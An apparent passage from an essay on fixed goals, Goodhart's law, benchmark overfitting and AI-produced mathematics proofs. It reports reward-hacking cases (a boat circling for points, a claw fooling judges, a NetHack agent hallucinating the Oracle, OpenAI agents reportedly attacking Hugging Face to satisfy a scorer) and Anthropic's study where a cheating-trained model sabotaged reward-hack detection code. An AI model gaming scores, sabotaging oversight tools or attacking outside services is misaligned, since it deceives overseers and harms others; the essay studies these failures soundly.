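Go is the best-known case of a fixed goal leading to a new idea. In March 2016, AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line. Players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line, and some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who led the project, calls the move a clear example of computer creativity.

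AlphaGo began by learning to predict the moves of strong human players, so it is not a pure example. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, with winning as its goal. Over 40 days it rediscovered the corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries. It then dropped some in favour of its own, which top players have since studied and adopted.

The fixed goal of winning did not mislead the Go program, even though many moves in Go look bad and pay off later. Its reward depended on the result of the game, and it learned to estimate its chance of winning from any position, so a sacrifice that often led to victory got a high value. The program also played against itself, so the difficulty rose with its ability while the goal stayed the same. Because its opponent was always about as strong as it was, even a small improvement could change the result. If it had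 started by playing Lee Sedol, it would have lost every game and learned almost nothing.

Deutsch could reply that a move is not an explanation, and that people had to work out why Move 37 was good. That is fair, but Lehman and Stanley's argument is about finding new things of any kind, so Go is a counterexample to its stronger versions. Dharna and colleagues conclude that learning from rewards can create new knowledge. They collected 26 anecdotes, many of them because they were surprising, so the collection shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often. Some of the anecdotes are about programs gaming their scores.

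AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, extends the approach to algorithms. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the model then makes further changes to versions that score well. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, 49, came from applying a 1969 method twice. OpenEvolve, ThetaEvolve and *TurboEvolve* (2026) develop the same idea. AI proofs have also met a criterion that people fixed beforehand.

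AlphaEvolve does use an idea from the critics of objectives, though. Its store of programs is partly modelled on MAP-Elites, a 2015 algorithm that keeps the best solution of each of many different types, rather than only the best overall. A mediocre program of an unusual type can therefore stay in the store long enough to lead to a better one. Keeping varied programs seems a better response to the hard maze than giving up on goals, at least where an evaluator can score every candidate.

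### New concepts and delayed value

In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) argue that successes like these leave out the most important kind of discovery. A program can search for better algorithms because somebody has supplied a programming language and a test. They think the great advances often came from new concepts, such as negative numbers, entropy and the gene, that changed what people could search for. They identify two gaps in AI, which they call the vocabulary gap and the verifier gap.

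The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of forming a new concept and keeping it for later use. Cao and Yang say that a useful concept should shorten the solutions to a family of problems by more, in total, than the length of its own definition. Suppose 100 problems each take 50 symbols to solve. If a new concept takes 200 symbols to define and cuts each solution to 20, the total falls from 5,000 symbols to 2,200. For a single problem, the same concept would raise the total from 50 to 220.

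They also require the concept to let the search solve some problems it couldn't solve before. As written, this requirement cancels the other one. They count an unsolvable problem as infinitely long, so the old total is infinite and any finite new total is an improvement, however clumsy the concept. They could fix this by adding up only the problems the search could already solve.

Cao and Yang imagine a model that has never been exposed to mathematics and sees five apples, seven chairs and three people. They say that no current system would come up with the concept of number and keep it for future use. This may be true, but it is a thought experiment, and few people would invent number unaided either. Cao and Yang mention an exception, DreamCoder, a program that writes programs. It finds fragments that recur in its solutions, stores them as new functions and uses them in later tasks. They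 object that it works only in narrow formal settings with a supplied evaluator, but DreamCoder still shows that a fixed evaluator doesn't prevent a system from adding to its own vocabulary.

The verifier gap is the difficulty of telling which new concepts are worth keeping. Sometimes the test is clear but slow, as when a drug needs years of clinical trials. Cao and Yang regard this as a practical problem, and it doesn't count against fixed tests, because a slow test can still be a good one. They think the deeper problem is that a concept's value may depend on questions that nobody can ask until the concept exists. If so, no existing score could measure its full value.

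This is a good argument against trusting an early score completely, but it probably overstates how much a new concept needs an evaluator that can predict its later value. Rudolf Clausius introduced entropy in the 1860s to state a law about heat, decades before anyone applied the idea to information. Gregor Mendel's hereditary factors immediately explained the ratios in his pea experiments. Both ideas were worth keeping because they solved existing problems, though most of their value came later. However, biologists largely ignored Mendel's work for more than 30 years, so human judges have a verifier gap too.

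Cao and Yang suggest that AI systems may need to explore in large populations and keep apparently useless ideas until a use turns up. This resembles novelty search's archive and has the same weakness. Storing ideas is easy, but a person or a program has to decide which ones deserve more work.

### When a fixed goal helps

A fixed goal is a good guide when people can check whether a solution meets it and when partial success shows how to do better. A combination lock meets only the first condition. Anyone can tell when it opens, but three right digits out of four feel the same as none, so the goal doesn't help people find the combination. In a deceptive maze, people can still recognise the exit when they reach it, but the goal misleads them along the way because moving closer to the exit leads into dead ends.

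The search method also affects whether partial success is informative. Earle and colleagues note that evolution fails to reproduce a Picbreeder picture when that picture is its only target, while gradient descent on a suitable network copies such pictures easily. A goal that misleads one kind of search can therefore guide another, so the failure of evolution in a maze is weak evidence that a fixed goal will mislead language models.

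Explanations are a harder case because fitting the data is only a rough guide to them. In 1543, Copernicus's Sun-centred system predicted the positions of the planets about as accurately as Ptolemy's Earth-centred one, so accuracy alone gave little reason to switch. In a small modern example, the version of Liu and colleagues' orbit networks that had learned the force predicted orbits less accurately than the other versions. A developer who wants explanations should therefore keep some candidates that score slightly worse but work in a different way.

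Deutsch doubts that fooling a judge for longer brings a program closer to being a person, which amounts to calling the test a deceptive objective. The history of chatbots partly supports him. Programs written to fool judges relied for decades on stock replies and changes of subject, and the network design behind today's far better chatbots came from research on machine translation. But the translation researchers also had a fixed goal, and they measured progress toward it with a standard benchmark.

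## What happens when a score becomes the target

Once a field has a standard benchmark, researchers compete to raise their scores on it. If Goodhart's law is right, this competition should make the benchmark less informative. That would be bad for anyone who relies on the scores, but it wouldn't show that the competition had made the systems worse. Either problem can occur without the other, but arguments about fixed tests often treat evidence of one as evidence of the other.

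### Four ways a measure can fail

In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart warned that statistical patterns usually break down once somebody tries to use them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the idea as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," and Marilyn Strathern popularized that version. Neither version explains why this happens. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

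Regressional Goodhart occurs because a score reflects partly quality and partly luck, so the highest scorer tends to be a lucky one. This happens whenever a developer has a language model write many answers and keeps the one an automatic judge scores highest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable for any measure that isn't exact.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when pushing a score very high produces unusual cases in which the score no longer tracks the goal. Dharna and colleagues describe Rainbow Teaming, a project that evolved prompts to provoke a language model into unsafe replies and used a classifier to rate how unsafe each reply was. The prompts eventually became so strange that the classifier labelled safe replies as unsafe, and the collection filled up with prompts that didn't provoke unsafe replies.

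Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example involving reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Informative answers tend to be both better and longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length. A chatbot can then raise its score by padding its answers without making them more informative.

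Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with aims of its own. People use a public benchmark to learn how well a model handles new questions, but the model's developer may want a high place on the leaderboard and train the model on the published questions. Manheim and Garrabrant regard adversarial Goodhart as the mechanism closest to Campbell's law, the observation about corrupted social statistics that the Texas school tests illustrate.

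### The best of 1,000 candidates

The regressional mechanism is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 candidate models. Each candidate's score is S = Q + E, where Q is its true quality, measured in standard deviations from the average, and E is the error in its test result. Suppose also that Q and E are independent and follow bell curves with equal spread.

The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Its expected quality is its score multiplied by quality's share of the total variance:

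E[Q | S] = S × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)) = 4.6 × ½ = 2.3

Half of the apparent gain is therefore error. If the error were spread twice as widely as quality, the winner would score about 7.2 but have an expected quality of 1.4.

The score overstates the chosen candidate's quality, but the developer has still done well. A quality of 2.3 is in roughly the top 1 percent of all candidates, and a developer who could see true quality directly would have reached only 3.2. Searching more candidates also helps, since the best scorer out of a million would have an expected quality of about 3.4. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to problems in the theory of AI agents, describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest kind to beat, because anyone who knows how large the errors tend to be can use Bayes' rule to correct for them, which here means halving every score.

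This reassuring result depends on very large errors being extremely rare, as they are in a bell curve. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they are uncommon but not negligible. As a rough illustration, suppose that one candidate in 1,000, regardless of quality, triggers a bug in the scoring program that adds 100 points. If the developer tests 100 candidates, probably none of them will trigger the bug, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.6. If the developer tests 1,000, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. When that happens, the winner is usually little better than average, so testing more candidates lowers the winner's overall expected quality to about 1.0.

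El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a general version of this point. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful, and show that the tail of the error distribution determines which applies. But as long as error is independent of quality, the top-scoring candidate can't on average be worse than one picked at random. It can be worse only if errors favour bad candidates, as they do when a system can exploit a bug instead of doing the work.

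### How far developers can push a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable connections) in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. This large model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices. They then optimised language models against a smaller model's score and recorded how the large model's score changed.

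True quality rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller reward model's score kept rising. The gain in true quality, R, followed one of two formulas:

- Picking the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from its original ones. The constant α determines how fast quality improves at first, and β determines how fast that improvement erodes.

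When picking the best of n answers, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. The KL divergence for this method is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d, its square root, grows very slowly with n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality would peak when picking from about 150 answers. Picking the top scorer from about 24 million would be no better than taking an answer at random.

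The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it successfully predicted the results with up to 60,000. Simple random error can't explain the fall, because it never makes quality decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, since the optimised answers became unlike any the reward model was trained on. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training comparisons also helped. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point worked no better than stopping early.

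These results are from the GPT-3 era, and the 6-billion-parameter judge was only a model of human preferences, so the experiment couldn't detect cases where people prefer the wrong answer. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might stop holding once models were capable enough to actively manipulate the score.

Later theory has made the penalty look less dependable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, a language model can get an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no better than when it started. When the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, the penalty works and true quality can rise without limit. A developer therefore needs to know how often the reward model makes enormous mistakes, which is hard to learn from its average accuracy.

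The automatic checks that developers favour for mathematics and code avoid the reward model's mistakes, but they can have loopholes.

### Boats, claws and hallucinated oracles

Dharna and colleagues' 2026 collection includes many examples of reward hacking. In the most famous, from 2016, researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the boat circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than human players' scores.

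Using human judges instead of a points system didn't solve the problem. In a 2017 experiment, people watched short videos of a simulated robot claw, filmed from a single camera, and chose the ones in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it looked as if it was holding the object. The researchers dealt with this by adding visual cues that helped the judges see depth.

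NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is a more worrying example because a better agent found a loophole that earlier ones had missed. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. In a 2024 experiment, an agent was credited with success 40 percent of the time, far more often than earlier agents, but it never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make every monster's appearance change at random. When a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, the program that checked the task recorded a success. The researchers suspected that their agent had found this trick because it explored more effectively.

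Language models can also exploit other language models. In the ACES project, one model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The aim was to cover every combination of skills. When the researchers started the system with only three example puzzles, the first model began adding comments that described its simple scripts as requiring skills such as tree traversal. The labelling model copied those descriptions into its labels, which made the collection look more diverse than it was. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model the code without the comments.

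In each of these cases, people noticed the trick because they looked at the system's behavior as well as its score. Most of the tricks were also harmless and fairly easy to block, which is less true of tricks by agents with access to real computers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to satisfy a benchmark's scorer.

### Leaked questions and chosen results

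Developers can also inflate a score by training the model on the test questions. This contamination may be accidental, since language models learn from huge collections of web pages and many benchmarks are on the web. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls leakage the most important pitfall in evaluation and proposes treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares its data online or sends it to a model.

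By that standard, nearly every well-known benchmark has leaked. The standard is sensible for a high-stakes test, but a leaked benchmark's scores aren't necessarily wrong, because a model may have seen a question without memorizing the answer. Stronger evidence of inaccurate scores came in February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real projects. OpenAI had found that leading models could reproduce the original solutions to some of the tasks. Many of the tasks that models often failed also had faulty checks, which rejected correct solutions.

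Companies can also mislead people by publishing only their best results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that a few large companies could test many versions and publish only the scores they liked. The site's operators disputed parts of the study. As with the best of 50 versions in the earlier example, part of the top score is probably luck, and readers who see only that score can't tell how much.

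Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, says in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026): "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Raising a score is expensive, he adds, but developers know much better how to do this than how to create a meaningful benchmark for the best models.

### Why benchmark competition worked anyway

Benchmarks have done a great deal to drive AI forward, despite the many ways they can go wrong. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts that in 1987 a speech benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA showed that the most advanced AI systems couldn't beat "dumb" statistical methods. According to the magazine, this helped bring on a long decline in interest and funding. The result was still useful, because statistical methods went on to dominate speech recognition.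 In 2012, an eight-layer neural network easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and started the boom in deep learning. Many researchers had doubted that such networks would ever work well, and the ImageNet result persuaded them faster than arguments had.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt tries to explain this success. He agrees with much of the case against benchmarks, including the charge that they encourage gaming. In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians recommended locking test data in a vault, but machine-learning researchers put it online and tuned their programs against it for years.

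Hardt argues that benchmarks are bad at measuring how good a model is but surprisingly good at showing which of two models is better. A model's accuracy usually changes on a different dataset, even a similar one, but the ranking of models often stays the same. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Researchers who want to improve on existing methods mostly need to know which method is better, so a reliable ranking is enough for a field to keep making progress.

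The best evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues remade two famous image tests. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. They then ran dozens of existing models on the new photographs. The table shows five of these models.

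| Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A-large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy on the new ImageNet photographs was 11 to 14 points lower than on the original test, a drop equivalent to about five years of progress. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. If a decade of tuning to the old test had caused the drop, the newer models should have lost the most, since their designers had had more time to adapt to it. Instead, they lost slightly less than the older models. On average, a model's new accuracy was 1.11 times its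 original accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a ten-point lead on the old test became an eleven-point lead on the new one.

This is strong evidence that years of competition on one public test produced real improvement. It doesn't show that ImageNet measured vision in general, because a test with poor construct validity can rank models consistently by the wrong property.

The ImageNet results are also a less reliable guide to language models. Everyone in the ImageNet competition trained on the same pictures, but nobody outside a company knows what data its language model was trained on. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student may simply have crammed more. To make the preparation more equal, he suggests training every model on the same task-specific data just before the test. Developers also now combine scores on many tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models to the ranking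 can change the order of the leaders. Each language benchmark therefore has to be checked for the stability that made ImageNet useful.

### How many models one test can judge

Statistical theory explains both why people worried about reusing tests and why the damage was smaller than they feared. Suppose an examiner has n = 10,000 held-out items and uses them to score k = 1,000 models that developers fixed before seeing any results. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard inequality, according to which the chance that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). Setting this chance to 5 percent gives

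ε = √(ln(2k / 0.05) / 2n) = √(10.6 / 20,000) ≈ 0.023

or about 2.3 percentage points. For a single model the figure would be 1.4 points, and for a million models 3.0. An examiner can therefore use one test on an enormous number of models, provided that nobody uses the scores to design the next model.

Feedback changes the calculation completely. With 10,000 items there are 10,001 possible scores, and a developer might react differently to each one. After 999 rounds, there are up to 10,001⁹⁹⁹ different models that the developer could have ended up with, and the guarantee has to cover all of them. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* gives the general guarantee, in which δ is the accepted chance of failure:

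ε = √(4(k ln(n + 1) + ln(2/δ)) / n)

For the same 10,000 items, 1,000 models and 5 percent chance of failure, this comes to about 190 percentage points. No accuracy score can be wrong by more than 100 points, so the guarantee is already useless at about 270 models.

A competitor can raise its score on a fixed test without learning anything about the subject. Suppose the test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and a competitor submits 1,000 lists of random answers. The competitor flips every answer in the lists that scored below half, then answers each question by a majority vote of the lists. The final list will score about 60 percent on this test, but the same method would score about 50 percent on new questions.

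Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a leaderboard that prevents this kind of cheating by revealing less. It works as follows:

1. The organiser keeps a record of the best published score so far and chooses a margin, such as five points.
2. When a new submission arrives, the organiser scores it privately on the held-out data.
3. If it beats the record by more than the margin, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
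4. Otherwise the organiser just repeats the old record.

Random lists almost never beat the record by five points, so the cheat in the example would keep seeing the same number and learn nothing from it. Honest competitors still find out when they have made a substantial improvement, but not whether a small change helped, which is a drawback when progress comes in small steps.

Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the Ladder's published best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test items, even if competitors adapt to every result. With 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, their detailed formula bounds the error at about 16 points with 95 percent confidence. That bound is loose, but a million submissions would raise it only to about 19. They also attacked an ordinary leaderboard and a version of the Ladder with submissions designed to maximize bias.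 The ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) later described another attack and an improved algorithm that withstood it better than earlier algorithms did.

Ordinary competitors don't behave like the cheat, however. On real submissions from a contest on the competition website Kaggle, the Ladder produced almost the same leaderboard as the usual method. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the public rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions with final rankings based on data that the organisers used only once, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One reason is that competitors' models resemble each other. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, pairs of ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images, compared with the 62 percent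 expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

The general guarantee describes the worst that feedback could do, and competitions show what it usually does when people are trying to build better models. For a company with a lot of money at stake, the effect may fall somewhere in between. An automated search over thousands of versions can exploit a test without anyone intending it.

### Whether the system got worse

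A second, independent measure can distinguish the two kinds of damage. The score has become less reliable if it has risen by more than the system's quality on the independent measure, and the system itself has got worse if that quality is lower than before. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the score overstated the model's quality, but the developer still ended up with an excellent model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, optimizing slightly past the peak left a model better than it was at the start, though worse than it was at the peak.

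In some cases the system clearly did get worse. Dharna and colleagues describe how a team at OpenAI trained a GPT model to write text that another model would rate as positive. The GPT model learned to turn every story into a wedding party, whatever the prompt. At least once it ended the story it was writing and began an unrelated one about a wedding. It got excellent scores for positive sentiment but had become useless for writing anything other than wedding stories.

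A reward hack can also stop a system from learning what it needs later. An agent that OpenAI trained to play the building game Minecraft found a glitch that made items it hadn't crafted appear in its inventory. The reward program counted these as crafted, but the agent couldn't use them, so it never had the crafting table it needed to make a pickaxe. Another version, with additional training on videos of people playing the first few minutes of the game, when they craft these items properly, didn't get stuck this way. Learning the intended method first can therefore protect a system from a flawed reward.

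In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more serious kind of damage in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to those tasks, for instance by cooperating with malicious users. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

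When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Getting a high score by cheating was apparently not enough to cause that misbehaviour; it also mattered whether the training context presented cheating as wrong. The experiment shows that a loophole in a reward can change a model's behaviour far beyond the task, and that fixing the score afterwards wouldn't undo the change. It doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect, because the researchers chose tasks that were easy to cheat on and described the cheats beforehand.

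These dangers all come from using a score to guide development. Testing a finished model without using the result to change it can't make the model worse, though a contaminated test may give a misleading result. ImageNet competitors aimed at a fixed score for years and their models also improved on new photographs, so Goodhart's law doesn't mean that aiming at a fixed score always makes a system worse.

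Some recent evidence suggests that fixed scores can even help make models better behaved. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) set AI agents to work on ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents had a score for each failure. They reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is good evidence that a fixed score can guide useful safety research when people know which failure they are looking for and how to measure it. It is much weaker evidence about failures that nobody yet knows how to measure.

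## Solved problems and understanding in mathematics

In 2026, AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved many other problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Whether a proof is correct is an unusually clear fixed external test, and most mathematicians accept that the AI systems passed it. But many worry that people are learning too little from the proofs.

### The medallists' argument

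On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They argue that the goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding and that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for it. Solving famous problems used to be a good proxy because known methods had usually failed on them, so a solution required a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. AI companies now solve such problems as benchmarks and often announce the results before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work. The medallists fear that mass-producing answers like this could do lasting damage to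 the field.

Calling a solution "a certain sign of new insights" overstates how reliably solved problems indicated understanding. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check well over a thousand cases, and many mathematicians complained that they had learned little from the proof. But such proofs were rare enough that a solution was still a useful sign of understanding.

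Terence Tao, one of the signatories, had explained the worry a month earlier in an essay, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). Solving problems, building theories and training students used to go together, so mathematicians could pursue one goal and expect progress on the others. Tao invokes Goodhart's law and argues that AI is likely to separate these goals, because generative AI is good at producing work that looks satisfactory and because the industry rewards achievements that make good headlines. The first reason is weak when a computer has checked the proof, since a proof that passes is correct as well as convincing, but the second still fully applies.

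The medallists care about what people understand, individually and as a community. Their complaint would still apply even if the AI understood its proofs perfectly, just as it would if a hermit solved every famous problem and never explained how. Deutsch asks whether the machine itself can create explanations, and answering that wouldn't settle the medallists' complaint.

Solving an open problem also uses it up, whereas thousands of models can classify the same benchmark photographs without anybody losing anything. People can invent endless new problems, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but few would teach anybody much. In a post on 8 September, Tao (2026) compared this to a country beside an ocean that is short of drinking water. He warned in the same thread that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. If so, mathematicians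 have a reason to stop sharing promising ideas.

A solved problem can still teach people something. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, recalls in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He started with cubes, a case that Leonhard Euler had settled more than 200 years earlier. He failed, but he discovered that repeatedly taking differences between successive terms in the sequence of cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125) eventually gives a constant, 6. He later understood the topic much better because he had found this himself.

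Professional mathematicians have less reason to work on a problem once someone else has claimed to have solved it. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis describes announcing his best theorem as a remark on the last slide of a talk and never writing out the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would develop it, but now thinks that claiming the result "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up". No AI was involved, so a rushed announcement can do this harm whether it comes from a person or an AI.

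### A disproof with a new idea

In May 2026, an OpenAI model answered a question that Paul Erdős had asked in 1946, and experts learned from the answer. Erdős wanted to know how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you draw n points on a flat surface. He used a square grid. The number 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, and shrinking the grid turns that distance into 1. Larger grids allow numbers with more such sums, but the number of pairs still grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model disproved this by finding arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for some fixed ε greater than zero.

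The points of Erdős's grid correspond to a number system called the Gaussian integers. The model replaced these with other number systems, using larger and larger ones as the number of points grew. Nine mathematicians published a simplified proof with comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They call the use of ever-larger systems a "novel ingredient", but say that the idea of trying other number systems was not entirely new and that much of the machinery was already in the literature.

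In their version, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the gain over Erdős's grid would appear only with far more points than anyone could ever draw. The value of the result therefore lies in what people can learn from it. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, asked whether mathematicians now understand this area better and answered "a moderated yes". The disproof showed that number theory is more useful for such questions than people had suspected. But it introduced no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

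Gowers, another of the nine, proposed estimating how much insight a proof needed from the shortest list of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, since an expert without hints could try all 2^k possible lists. Ten bits allow about a thousand lists, and thirty allow about a billion. "Look for a counterexample" takes only one bit to state, although it gave more than one bit of information here because hardly anyone expected the conjecture to be false. Gowers guessed that the whole list for this result would be fairly short. The list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture, which brought surprising new tools into the subject, would be considerably longer.

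On this account, the model succeeded largely because it could draw on a vast literature and spend time on ideas that seemed unlikely to work. Gowers was relieved that it had found a counterexample and not a proof, but he expected AI to soon solve problems that would be harder to explain away. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that in August he still observed that most of the celebrated results were counterexamples, though he stressed that models could also prove difficult statements. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 counterexamples among them, or 21 percent.

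The record of the model's reasoning about Erdős's problem also bears on Deutsch's claim that present systems don't make conjectures for a reason. The model considered that the best arrangements might need enormously complicated number systems, suggested that this nuisance could itself be a source of counterexamples, and concluded that "Number fields deserve a closer look." This looks like a conjecture made for a reason. One passage can't show whether the model could criticise and reuse the idea as a person would, but recall alone doesn't explain the passage.

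### A proof that was hard to learn from

The Navier–Stokes proof had a very different reception. Engineers and physicists use the equations every day, but mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow could develop until the equations break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the equations can "blow up" in this way. Some 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, at a cost of roughly $6–10 million by the estimate in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

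The resulting paper is 166 pages long. Few mathematicians doubt that it is correct, but James Maynard, a medallist at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said, "The paper is not written for humans." He complained that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, or how the idea might be useful elsewhere, but he thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

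Those comments came only two weeks after the announcement, and mathematicians often need years to digest a long proof. The comparison with Erdős's problem is also uneven. People at OpenAI had improved the exposition of that proof, and the nine mathematicians then simplified it further. For instance, Will Sawin saw that one prime number was enough where the model had used many. That proof is therefore instructive partly because of human work that the Navier–Stokes proof had not yet received.

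The race to finish first made the writing worse. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were closing in on the Navier–Stokes problem, also using AI. Buckmaster says OpenAI's announcement forced him to publish preliminary results before he was happy with the writing. This is good evidence for the medallists' claim that competition over benchmarks can damage exposition, though one episode can't show how large the effect is across mathematics.

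The October release made the backlog much larger. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new, and criticises OpenAI for spreading 372 results over 719 files without properly crediting earlier ideas. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite the papers. Volunteers are therefore doing much of the work of making the solutions useful to others, although OpenAI gets the headlines for solving the problems.

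### What a proof checker establishes

A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed logical rules. Fatigue and the author's reputation don't affect the check. But people still have to examine the definitions and assumptions the proof starts from and the theorem it ends with.

*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. This version assumes two earlier theorems, and the researchers compared their formal statements by hand with the published originals. A separate Lean version, about 33,000 lines long, relies on the same two theorems.

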